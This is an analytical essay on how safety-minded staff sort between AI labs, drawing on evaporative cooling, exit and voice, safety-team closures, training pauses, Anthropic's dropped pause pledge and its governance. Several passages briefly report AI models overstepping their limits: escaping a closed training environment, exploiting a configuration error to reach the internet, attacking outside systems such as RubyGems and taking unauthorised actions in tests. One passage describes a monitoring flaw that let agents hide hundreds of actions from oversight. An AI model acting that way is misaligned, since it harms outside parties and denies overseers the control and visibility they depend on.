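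Selective hiring could produce the whole difference. Suppose people who would sign the letter were about 3.3 times as likely as other recruits to end up at Anthropic rather than OpenAI. With a signing rate of 3.2% at OpenAI, Anthropic's would be 9.6%, even if nobody changed their mind after joining. Some of this sorting could come from applicants choosing a lab they agree with, and some from the lab choosing among applicants. Anthropic reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up AI research for safety reasons and its shares became worthless.

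Adaptation could produce the same result. If Anthropic hired people exactly like OpenAI's staff, and one in 15 of those who would not have signed came to support the letter after joining, its signing rate would also be 9.6%. Those who changed their minds might have learned about the risks from colleagues or adopted the company's view. The Hadza honey games raised the same question about choice and adaptation.

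Any mix of these explanations is possible, and the letter is not enough to distinguish them because it records each person only once. The best evidence would come from confidential surveys that asked the same people the same questions before they joined a lab, soon afterwards and a few years later. If Anthropic's recruits differed from OpenAI's before they started, people were sorting themselves or the labs were selecting them. If the two groups began alike and then moved apart, they were adapting to their workplaces. The surveys would also have to follow people who left, since a lab's average commitment can rise just because less committed employees leave.

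People with job offers from both Anthropic and OpenAI would make an especially useful comparison. They have passed both selection processes, so any difference between those who choose Anthropic and those who choose OpenAI comes from their own preferences. Surveying them before they decide would measure that difference, and surveying them again after a year would show how much each lab had changed them.

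Researchers could run a rougher test with public information by looking up when each named signatory joined their lab and calculating signing rates by length of service. If new recruits at Anthropic signed about as often as people who had been there for years, adaptation probably wasn't the main cause, unless it happens within weeks. A rate that rose with length of service would be harder to interpret, because committed people might stay longer. The test would also exclude the quarter of Anthropic's signatories who withheld their names.

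None of this would show what OpenAI's employees believed before the split. For that, researchers would need documents from 2020 or earlier, such as internal surveys, messages or records of who objected to particular decisions.

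## What departures do to the lab left behind

Anthropic's staff may be more concerned about safety than OpenAI's partly because OpenAI became less cautious when some of its most worried employees left. Arithmetic suggests that this effect should be small, since losing a few people barely changes a large group's average. But "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay about cults, and *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a book by the economist Albert Hirschman, both give reasons to expect a larger one.

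### Evaporative cooling

Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by holding it behind an energy barrier that only the fastest atoms can cross. Each atom that escapes takes more than the average energy with it, so the average energy of the rest falls. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, the AI safety writer Yudkowsky (2007) proposed that something similar happens to groups of people.

Some cults become more fanatical after a prophecy fails. The usual explanation is that members who have given away their property can't bear to admit a mistake, so they come to believe more strongly. Yudkowsky pointed out that this can also happen without anyone changing their mind, because the least convinced members tend to leave first. In a famous study of a flying saucer cult, one member walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land.

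As in any assortative split, the average view of those who stay shifts even if nobody changes their mind. When moderates leave, that average becomes more extreme. Yudkowsky adds that undecided members then hear arguments from only one side and may become more extreme themselves. He suggests that this happened to the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand. Many left after a scandal over her affair with a leading disciple, and those who stayed were reportedly more fanatical than the original group had been.

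Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, give a reason to expect this second effect. They argue that people put too much weight on what others say when the group around them is unrepresentative, and that this can produce extremism. Yudkowsky's examples are anecdotes, and he doesn't measure how much of the change came from departures rather than from people changing their minds.

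In his examples, the doubters leave and the believers remain. At an AI lab, the people who leave over safety usually believe most strongly in the danger, so the average level of concern falls. But they also doubt the company the most, and in that respect the lab resembles the cult. The colleagues who stay are less worried about AI and more inclined to trust their managers.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. The people who care most about quality often leave first if they have somewhere better to go, and they would also have complained most effectively. For instance, when the parents who care most about teaching move their children to private schools, the state school loses the people who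 would have fought hardest to improve it.

Hirschman's account fits AI labs more closely than Yudkowsky's account of cults does, because the people who leave are the ones who care most. It also concerns pressure on leaders rather than average beliefs. A lab could lose most of its internal criticism even if its typical employee's views hardly changed.

Leaders may listen to people because they could leave, so exit doesn't always weaken voice. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later response to Hirschman, argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily or can't leave at all, and respond less when leaving is possible but difficult. AI labs may well fall in between, because a famous researcher can get another job within days, while a less famous colleague may have to give up unvested shares.

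A public resignation can also make the people who stay more vocal. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, a former colleague wrote that he had taken "the group chat public", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Employees at several labs then discussed how to organise, and some urged top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Anthropic lost one critic, but his exit seems to have encouraged many others. Hirschman's concern applies better to people who leave quietly, as most employees do.

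### When a few people matter

A small fall in average concern can have a large effect if influence depends on a minimum number of people. Suppose the invented laboratory of 150 reviews every new model for safety before release, and the review needs 25 committed people to keep up. The laboratory has 30. Then ten people, six of them committed, leave to found a competitor. The committed share of the staff falls only from 20% to 17%, but the 24 committed people who remain are too few to keep the review working.

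If the ten had left at random, about two would have been committed, and the review would almost certainly have continued. Losing six committed people would also have made no difference to the review if the laboratory had started with 60.

A team or a senior post can work in the same way. When any one committed person leaves the hypothetical lab, the committed share falls by half a percentage point. But if that person ran the safety team, the committed staff who remain may also lose their access to the chief executive and their claim on the budget.

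A senior person's departure can affect safety even if that person was not especially committed to it. Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between the company's safety researchers and its commercial staff. When she left in autumn 2024, both groups lost someone who could rule in their favour, so the effect on safety depended on who settled the arguments after her.

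### The safety teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. The company disbanded it almost immediately after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, according to Salib's *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024).

Leike's complaint about computing power suggests that the team never had reliable access to the 20% share that OpenAI promised. Closing the team left nobody with a clear claim to that share. OpenAI may have given some of it to alignment researchers elsewhere in the company, but there seems to be no public record of how much.

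Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that OpenAI dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team in February 2026 and gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of "chief futurist". OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to help keep the development of AGI true to the company's founding aim of benefiting humanity. Achiam said the team's research was coming to an end.

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led the safety systems group for two years, left the company. OpenAI had already moved its safety organisation under a research leader once in the previous two years (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

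The July merger is harder to interpret than the closures because the safety teams still existed afterward. Safety staff who work closely with researchers can raise problems during a model's development, when changes are easier. But an executive responsible for both research progress and safety has to trade one against the other, and the company may no longer have anyone of equal rank whose only job is to argue for safety. The effect depends on how Glaese uses her authority, which outsiders can't easily observe.

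### Did departures cause the changes?

The departures from OpenAI's Superalignment team came before its closure. OpenAI kept the team while the company's chief scientist co-led it, and closed it within days of his resignation. The team's two leaders may therefore have been protecting it, as we would expect if its influence depended on senior posts.

But the team was probably in difficulty before anybody resigned. If Leike's account is right, it already lacked computing power. According to Fortune (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, said he began to worry about OpenAI's culture before the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats after Altman returned. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on risks, and said that communications and lobbying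 staff had gained more say over what was appropriate to publish.

In this version of events, OpenAI's priorities changed, some safety staff left in response, and their departure made it easier to close what remained. The departures may therefore have been both an effect and a cause.

Salib thinks it implausible that OpenAI simply closed a team it no longer needed, because Sutskever and Leike were talented enough to move to equally well-paid work on making AI more capable. He concludes that either OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously or the people who left were deluded. He leaves out the more ordinary possibility that managers who still cared about safety fell out with these researchers over money, authority or method. Sutskever's departure is particularly weak evidence for Salib's view, because accounts of why he left conflict.

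OpenAI responded to the criticism that month by trying to reassure the public (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Within weeks of closing the team, it announced a new Safety and Security Committee (Morris, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, 2024). Altman was to lead the committee, which is unlikely to have satisfied Kokotajlo, who had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership. The departures therefore seem to have weakened one safety body and prompted the company to create another.

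The later reorganisations happened in a different order. OpenAI dissolved the mission alignment team even though its leader was staying at the company, so losing him can't have been the cause. According to Stan, Heidecke's exit in July 2026 followed the restructuring. He might have left because of it, or the company might have planned both together. The three cases suggest that management decisions reshaped OpenAI's safety work more than departures did, although the loss of Sutskever and Leike probably hastened the end of Superalignment.

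### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI voluntarily slowed down several times in 2026, which we would not expect if departures had left it without caution. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

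Later that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Employees and managers also spoke in favour of slowing down. Senior researchers at OpenAI signed the July letter on pacing AI development, and in September Altman told staff he was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, according to The Irish Times.

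Both pauses followed incidents, however, which makes them hard to read as signs of commitment. A lab might pause often because it is careful and more likely to stop after an incident, or because it is careless and has more incidents, and counting pauses can't distinguish these explanations. A better measure would be how quickly each lab reacts to incidents of similar severity and how much it gives up when it does.

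Anthropic is a rough comparison because it had gained safety researchers from OpenAI. It also took steps to pause training after its own models took unauthorised actions during tests, according to Fortune (2026). Because the two labs had such different histories, the incidents are a more likely explanation for their similar reactions than the make-up of their staff. Both companies were reportedly still working on more powerful models (Fortune, 2026).

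Fortune describes the pauses as partly a response to the July letter, which would mean OpenAI still employed enough worried people to influence its decisions. But the incidents happened around the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed. The Irish Times reports that both companies were planning to list on the stock market within a year, feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down together, and faced strong Chinese competitors. The last two discourage a pause. A listing could encourage or discourage one, since investors want growth but dislike scandals.

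The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of caution than the pauses, because OpenAI appears to have acted on its own tests before the model had harmed anyone outside the company. But the company would also have had commercial reasons to hold the model back, particularly after a summer of bad publicity, because a model that exceeds its authority is a poor product.

The pauses were also fairly short. OpenAI put real effort into its precautions but gave up weeks of training rather than months. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the September pause ended on 1 October. By then OpenAI had cut its training environments off from the internet and set teams of AI agents to search for ways out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new system, in which models train offline.

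The events of 2026 rule out the strongest version of evaporative cooling, in which the people who remain are unwilling to stop for anything. They don't show that OpenAI was as careful as it would have been if its former safety staff had stayed. Those people might have prevented some of the incidents or persuaded the company to act sooner. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software repository, in May, so the July merger is unlikely to have caused the problems. The 2024 departures could have contributed, but nothing on the public record connects them to a particular failure.

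### Bengio's case for leaving

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked employees of the leading labs to resign if they put safety first (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio 2026). He wrote as a scientist who had trained some of them and who regretted ignoring warnings about his own work.

His first premise is that no company or country is prepared to build advanced AI safely, and many people who stay would agree. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade is above 10%. Hubinger also said the company had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, though he thought it was trying its best. So people can accept this premise and still disagree about whether to leave.

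Bengio also expects government regulation to arrive too late, even though the companies are asking for it. If he is right, restraint has to come from the labs or their employees. But that isn't a reason to leave rather than stay, because an employee could press for restraint from inside.

Bengio argues that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. The first point is a weaker reason to leave than it seems, because safety work that is insufficient overall can still do some good, and a person deciding whether to resign needs to know how much difference their own work makes. A stronger objection to staying would be that safety work helps companies release powerful models sooner by fixing problems that would have delayed them. In that case, a successful safety researcher might increase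 the danger.

Bengio rejects the most common reason for staying in the race, that somebody worse would otherwise win. Months earlier, he told Fortune (2026) that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic think they must remain at the frontier to do any good. Coxon found the same belief among his colleagues at Anthropic. Every company can reason this way, and although at most one can be right that it is the most responsible, the argument could be sound for that one.

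Finally, Bengio says people who leave have somewhere useful to go. His own nonprofit, LawZero, aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He says it lacks time and people. Bengio is openly recruiting for his own organisation here, which is a reason to examine this premise with care.

He concedes there are reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. He doesn't condemn those who continue, but he warns them about motivated reasoning, because he once told himself the risks were remote so he could keep doing work he loved. His experience is a good reason for employees to check their motives, but it doesn't show that their conclusion is wrong, and people who leave can have self-serving motives too.

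### The case for staying

In 2024, Salib gave much of the practical case for staying at OpenAI while explaining why the resignations there alarmed him. He said OpenAI had the best AI systems to study, talented colleagues and enormous resources, and that its employees were well placed to warn others if a truly dangerous system arrived.

Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that employees should object loudly to bad decisions and sometimes resign in public. He thinks this pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved, partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing and partly because the companies fear losing staff. He also thinks events may move too fast for governments to respond, so people need to be able to pressure the companies directly.

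Wiblin's example is a draft federal law that Anthropic privately circulated. He says it would have made it very hard for anyone to halt a dangerous AI project. After public criticism, the company said it would rewrite part of the draft. This shows that pressure can work, but much of the pressure came from outside the company, and Wiblin thought the promised changes didn't go far enough.

Voice also depends on people feeling safe to use it. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said they feared that the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged others from speaking openly, according to the Associated Press. The Indian Express reports that one of them, Jasmine Wang, warned remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. OpenAI denies that it dismissed the researchers for speaking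 out. But if employees believe Wang, the company could lose criticism from many people who still work there.

### One more person inside or outside

Most of the disagreement comes down to how much difference one person makes in each place. Suppose that someone's work inside a lab lowers the risk of catastrophe by I but also speeds up dangerous development, which raises the risk by H. The best job outside would lower the risk by O. Leaving is then better if:

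O > I − H

Bengio assumes that I is small, because competition overrides safety work, and that H may be substantial. He also assumes that O is large, because organisations like LawZero have money and a plan but too few people. Those who stay tend to assume that I is large, because the lab has the most advanced models and makes the decisions that matter. They often assume that H is small, because the race will continue without them.

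All three numbers depend on the job and on who would fill the vacancy. Coxon trained new models, so his direct contribution to safety was probably small and his contribution to speed larger. For someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour, it may be the other way round. If the lab would hire an equally careful and capable replacement, I and H are both close to zero, and even a modest job outside would do more good. If the replacement would care much less, or the post would stay empty, leaving could do a lot of harm.

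Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join the evaluator METR, gave more weight to working outside the labs. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. He wanted companies to disclose incidents and their progress towards self-improving AI, meet minimum standards and let independent assessors check them. An employee can't easily provide that scrutiny. METR's access to the labs may also still give him some of the information that Bengio cites as a reason to stay.

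The outside work still depends on people inside the lab. METR relied on OpenAI's Tomek Korbak when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, but only OpenAI's staff could fix it. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this.

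Thresholds complicate the choice further. In the invented laboratory, the safety review needs 25 committed people and has 30, so it can lose five without harm but stops when a sixth leaves. Each of the six could have been right that resigning alone would change nothing. Bengio addresses his appeal to everyone at once, so the loss to consider is the one that would follow if many people accepted it. A new organisation may also need a minimum number of people before it can do anything useful, so a group that leaves together could achieve more than the same people leaving one at a time.

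## Whether founding differences last as an organisation grows

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic's seven founders made up only 0.13% of its 5,300 employees. Whether the 2020 split still affects how the company behaves depends on how far the founders passed their views on to newcomers and how much power they kept.

### Dilution

Suppose that a new organisation has n founders and a share q of them has some trait. It then hires until it has M members, and a share h of the hires has the trait. If nobody leaves, the share in the whole organisation is:

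[nq + (M − n)h]/M = h + (n/M)(q − h)

The founders' effect on the average therefore halves each time the organisation doubles in size. If all ten founders are committed to safety and 20% of hires are, the committed share is 60% at 20 staff, 28% at 100 and 20.2% at 5,000. If the parent lab also has 5,000 staff, 20% of them committed, F between the two labs is about 0.000004. A random split of 10,000 people would on average produce an F 25 times as large.

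New recruits may, however, resemble the people who are already there. Let s be the current share of staff with the trait and h₀ the share among the people available for hire. If the share among recruits is h₀ + a(s − h₀), then a measures how strongly the existing staff pull the recruits towards themselves. At a = 0 they have no effect, and at a = 1 recruits match them exactly. The share in the organisation is then approximately:

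h₀ + (q − h₀)(n/M)^(1 − a)

The table gives the committed share for the same ten founders when h₀ is 20%.

| Staff | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 77% | 90% |
| 100 | 28% | 45% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 20.8% | 28% | 52% |
| 5,000 | 20.2% | 24% | 43% |

For half of the founding difference to survive at 5,000 staff, *a* would have to be about 0.89. The pull could come from selective hiring, newcomers adapting to their colleagues, or both. Founders can also affect what an organisation does without changing its average member, by keeping control of decisions or writing rules that bind people who don't share their views.

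### Imprinting

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965) that organisations keep features of the period in which they began. He compared American industries and found that those founded in the same period still had similar workforces long afterwards. Researchers now call this imprinting.

Stinchcombe argued that an old feature of an organisation might last because it still works best, because people have come to value it or have an interest in keeping it, or because the organisation faces too little competition to need to change. AI labs compete fiercely, so the third reason doesn't apply to them. A habit of caution would therefore last only if its benefits outweighed its drawbacks or if people were determined to keep it.

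His evidence concerned whole industries rather than individual founders. From the mid-1990s, James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton studied nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. They asked how the founders had originally planned to choose and keep employees and coordinate their work. Some had wanted people who fitted the culture and felt attached to the company, while others had preferred formal rules and job descriptions.

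*Building the Iron Cage* (1999) reported that companies whose founders had favoured formal rules later had more managers and administrators than similar companies, especially compared with those whose founders had relied on employees' attachment. *Labor Pains* (2001) found that changing the founders' model made more employees leave, and that this turnover hurt the companies' later performance.

Founders' early ideas can therefore outlast the period when everyone works in one room. But these companies were young, and few were close to the size of Anthropic in 2026. A way of managing people is also easier to keep than a trait that costs the company money, because competitors gain little when a rival has fewer managers.

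### Hiring, adapting and leaving

In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described how an organisation's staff become alike. People apply to places that suit them, the organisation picks those who fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. In 1998, Schneider and colleagues tested this with personality data on about 13,000 managers from 142 organisations, and found that managers in the same organisation were more alike than chance would predict. Chance alone would produce an F of only about 0.01 in a sample like this, so the study could have detected quite weak sorting. The result supports Schneider's account but doesn't show that organisations are close to uniform.

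In a 1991 study, Jennifer Chatman followed 171 new auditors at eight large American accounting firms. Those whose values already matched the firm's were more satisfied and stayed longer. Those who went through more intensive socialisation, such as time with mentors and at company events, came to fit the firm's values better. Apparently, firms can both hire people who share their values and bring new employees closer to those values.

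Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the first of Schneider's steps at his own company. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

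This is weaker evidence of sorting than it sounds. thezvi points out that job candidates at Anthropic have to show that they fit its culture, so they have a reason to cite the practice whether or not it mattered to them. If rivals do copy the practice, as Amodei wants, labs would become more careful on average but less different from one another. That would be good for safety, but it would lower F.

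The last step, people leaving, has had little time to change the makeup of Anthropic's staff. If 20% of a group of recruits are committed, and 10% of the committed ones and 20% of the others leave each year, the committed share of those who remain rises only to 26% after three years. Most of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had been there for less than two years. Some of the departures also went against this pattern, since Jacob Coxon and Mrinank Sharma both warned about safety when they left. In a farewell post quoted by The Decoder, Sharma wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

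Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 to 5,300 in 21 months. If recruits had been a random sample of the labour market, that growth alone would have cut any difference between its staff and the labour market to 18% of its earlier size. If recruits had been halfway between Anthropic's existing staff and the labour market (a = 0.5), 42% of the difference would have remained.

The company's use of AI has probably slowed this dilution. According to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, quarterly revenue grew 86-fold between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, while headcount grew five- to sixfold. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. If Anthropic had needed to hire in proportion to its revenue, it could hardly have been selective about whom it hired.

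### The founders' control

Anthropic's seven founders have all stayed, and they hold power far out of proportion to their number. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their posts. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer, Sam McCandlish chief architect and Tom Brown chief compute officer. Chris Olah leads research on what happens inside AI models, and Jack Clark leads the Anthropic Institute.

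Below the founders, many senior managers come from ordinary technology companies. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) profiles Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram who joined in 2024 to run products, and Rahul Patil, who came from the payments company Stripe in October 2025. Patil replaced McCandlish as chief technology officer and reports to Daniela Amodei. These managers have skills that the founding group lacked. They may also care about safety, but Anthropic probably didn't choose them mainly for that reason.

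Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a share structure that protects the founders' position. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a company controlled by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The founders decide by majority how to cast those votes, so four of them can settle any ordinary shareholder vote. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that a founder keeps a say even after selling or giving away up to 98% of their shares.

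The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, but could replace directors until the board was willing to dismiss him.

According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can also overrule the Trust if the employees support them, and the Trust will take over running the company only when enough founders have left. He considers the Trust a good governance body, but not one designed for AI safety.

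Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in the prospectus, which warns that Anthropic may not achieve that purpose.

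This structure allows Anthropic to accept costs for the sake of safety but does not require it to. Directors could defend delaying a profitable model by pointing to the company's purpose, or defend releasing it by arguing that Anthropic needs revenue to influence the industry. Because the structure keeps the company guided by the founders' judgement, it preserves their original caution only as long as they remain cautious.

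### The pledge to pause

Written rules are supposed to hold even when leaders change their minds. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards that more capable models would need. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a binary trigger in the policy that required Anthropic to stop training once AI reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain of safety.

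Version 3 of the policy dropped that pledge in February 2026, 29 months after the first version. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks its models pose. As thezvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if a competitor has already released a similar one. In a follow-up post, thezvi notes that major advances in capability now need approval from senior executives, the board and the Trust, but that Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time.

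Kaplan, one of the seven founders, told *Time* that commitments by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. He argued that the world would be no safer if Anthropic stopped and everyone else continued. A board member also defended the change, saying the company should not bind itself in advance.

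This reasoning is partly sound, because a pause by one lab does little good if its rivals fill the gap within weeks, and no one writing a rule in 2023 could have anticipated how many companies would be at the frontier by 2026. But rivals already existed in 2023, and a pledge has little value if it applies only when it is easy to keep. thezvi argues that people relied on the old pledge, and that abandoning it makes future agreements between labs harder to trust. He also credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly rather than quietly breaking the rule later.

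The change brought this part of Anthropic's written policy closer to that of OpenAI, the lab its founders left over safety. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements, under some conditions, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Dilution is a poor explanation for the change, because the people who gave up the pledge were either founders or had backgrounds much like theirs. Kaplan had been at Anthropic from the start. Holden Karnofsky, the executive who argued for the change, had not been there when the company made the commitments, but he had worried about the dangers of AI for years before he joined.

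### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead its internal research infrastructure team, and left in about September 2026. On 1 December he published a 4,000-word open letter to his former colleagues. According to Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, he wrote that he had "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed".

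Zarkesh describes a gradual shift at Anthropic. The company first questioned whether to work on making models more capable at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually grew comfortable with models that help build their successors. He cites changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, as further evidence.

He doesn't think his colleagues stopped caring. Many of them believe that only Anthropic will take the right precautions, which gives them "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead". The worse they think of OpenAI, the more easily they can justify moving faster themselves. On this account, commitment to safety can speed up the race when people also distrust their rivals.

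A lab formed through a quarrel is especially prone to such distrust, because its founders left the parent lab after concluding that they couldn't rely on its leaders. The split that sorted people by concern for safety may also have made the two labs less able to cooperate.

Zarkesh arrived more than three years after the founding, so he can't have seen the earliest stages of this shift. He was better placed to observe his last two years there, because he led a team close to the research. He also credits Anthropic with bringing in outside evaluators and delaying the training of its next models. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

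As a remedy, he proposes that the heads of the two labs talk to each other. In November, OpenAI published data on its models' pretraining, which labs normally guard closely, and he praises it for doing so without any assurance that others would follow. If he is right about that gesture, part of the narrowing came from OpenAI becoming more cooperative.

### Costs that Anthropic still accepts

Amodei publicly answered a similar charge from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi sets out both men's evidence.

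Calvin listed Anthropic's huge spending on computing power, its use of Claude to speed up AI research and the end of its commitment to stop unilaterally. He also cited a letter to Congress that blamed attacks by Claude mainly on misconfigured tests, a claim the company later walked back.

Amodei pointed to strict filters on biological information, support for a California safety law and for export controls, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He also mentioned a contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund, and a clash with the US Department of War. The department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a federal court ruled in August 2026 was unlawful retaliation, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

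thezvi accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a good deal, though he thinks that circumstances forced its hand in several cases. They also vary in what they say about safety commitment. The dispute with the department shows that Anthropic will lose business over a principle, but a company could take that stand without much fear of catastrophe. The delay of Mythos, one of its most capable models, is more relevant. Amodei said that holding the model back from February to June 2026 had probably cost the company much of a lead of several months.

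On 30 November Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, to improve its security and alignment work. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Acting alone went further than the company's offer earlier in the year to slow down only if its rivals did too.

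Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either measure. The company set the original date, and it decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety rather than capability work. It also kept releasing products. But Anthropic had already reported a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so some delay probably happened.

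A delay of at least six weeks is a real sacrifice, but it doesn't set Anthropic apart, because OpenAI also gave up weeks of training in 2026 and shelved a model it had planned to release. OpenAI's earlier pauses followed incidents, while Anthropic said its delay was preventive, though by then its own models had also attacked outside systems during tests. The Mythos delay is better evidence that the two labs still differ, because it lasted months and came before the summer's incidents became public.

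### Faded commitment or stronger competition

The loss of the pledge could mean that people at Anthropic came to care less about safety, or that they cared as much as before but competition changed what they did. Suppose that a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe by Δ, that the lab values each unit of risk reduction at v, and that the pause would cost it K. The lab will then pause if:

vΔ > K

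If commitment fades, v falls. Competition reduces Δ, because rivals continue while the lab waits, and raises K, because customers and researchers can go elsewhere.

K has certainly risen. Tech Trenches puts Anthropic's value at around $4 billion when the company made the pledge and $380 billion in the month it dropped the pledge. A pause that reduced the company's value by 1% would therefore have cost $40 million in 2023 and $3.8 billion in February 2026. Because of that increase, a lab could rationally make the pledge in 2023 and withdraw it in 2026 without any change in v.

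In June 2026 Anthropic said that slowing AI's ability to improve itself would be good, but that everyone might be less safe if this let "the least cautious actors catch up" (quoted in Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*). By this argument, Δ could be negative for a lab that pauses alone. If so, caring more about safety strengthens the case against pausing, which is the pattern that worries Zarkesh.

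The evidence about individuals suggests v has not collapsed. Anthropic's staff signed the July letter on pacing AI at a higher rate than those of other labs, and senior people who stayed at the company endorsed Coxon's warning under their own names. But nobody measured commitment among the early staff, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed. Commitment could also have declined among the few people who make the decisions. Each founder stood to receive about $250 million just from the shares they planned to sell at the listing. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but Mint notes that the pledges aren't binding.

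Competition therefore seems the better explanation, but a less committed company would offer the same one. Support for rules that bind every lab equally would help distinguish a committed company from a less committed one, since under such rules rivals couldn't do what the company had agreed not to. Amodei has asked Congress to make all frontier labs wait 60 to 90 days before using new models to build their successors, which fits a company that still cares and feels trapped by the race. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated, which would have made dangerous projects very hard to halt, fits less well. How hard the company pushes for a rule that would make it lose a lead will be better evidence than either document.

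The two explanations have different consequences for selection between labs. If commitment fades, the difference between labs disappears, and only another sorted split or new hiring could restore it. If competition only suppresses commitment, the difference remains but doesn't affect what the labs do. It could matter again under an enforceable agreement, when careful staff might do more than the rules require.

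### What new labs inherit

The effect of selection between groups builds up over time only if the differences between them last. If the gap in commitment between two labs shrinks to a fraction λ of its size each year, the between-group variance shrinks to λ² of its size, because variance depends on the square of the gap. If the labs stay the same relative size and commitment affects success equally each year, the total effect of selection over many years is 1/(1 − λ²) times the effect in the first year. That is 5.3 times if 90% of the gap survives each year but only 1.3 times if half does, however strongly the original split sorted people.

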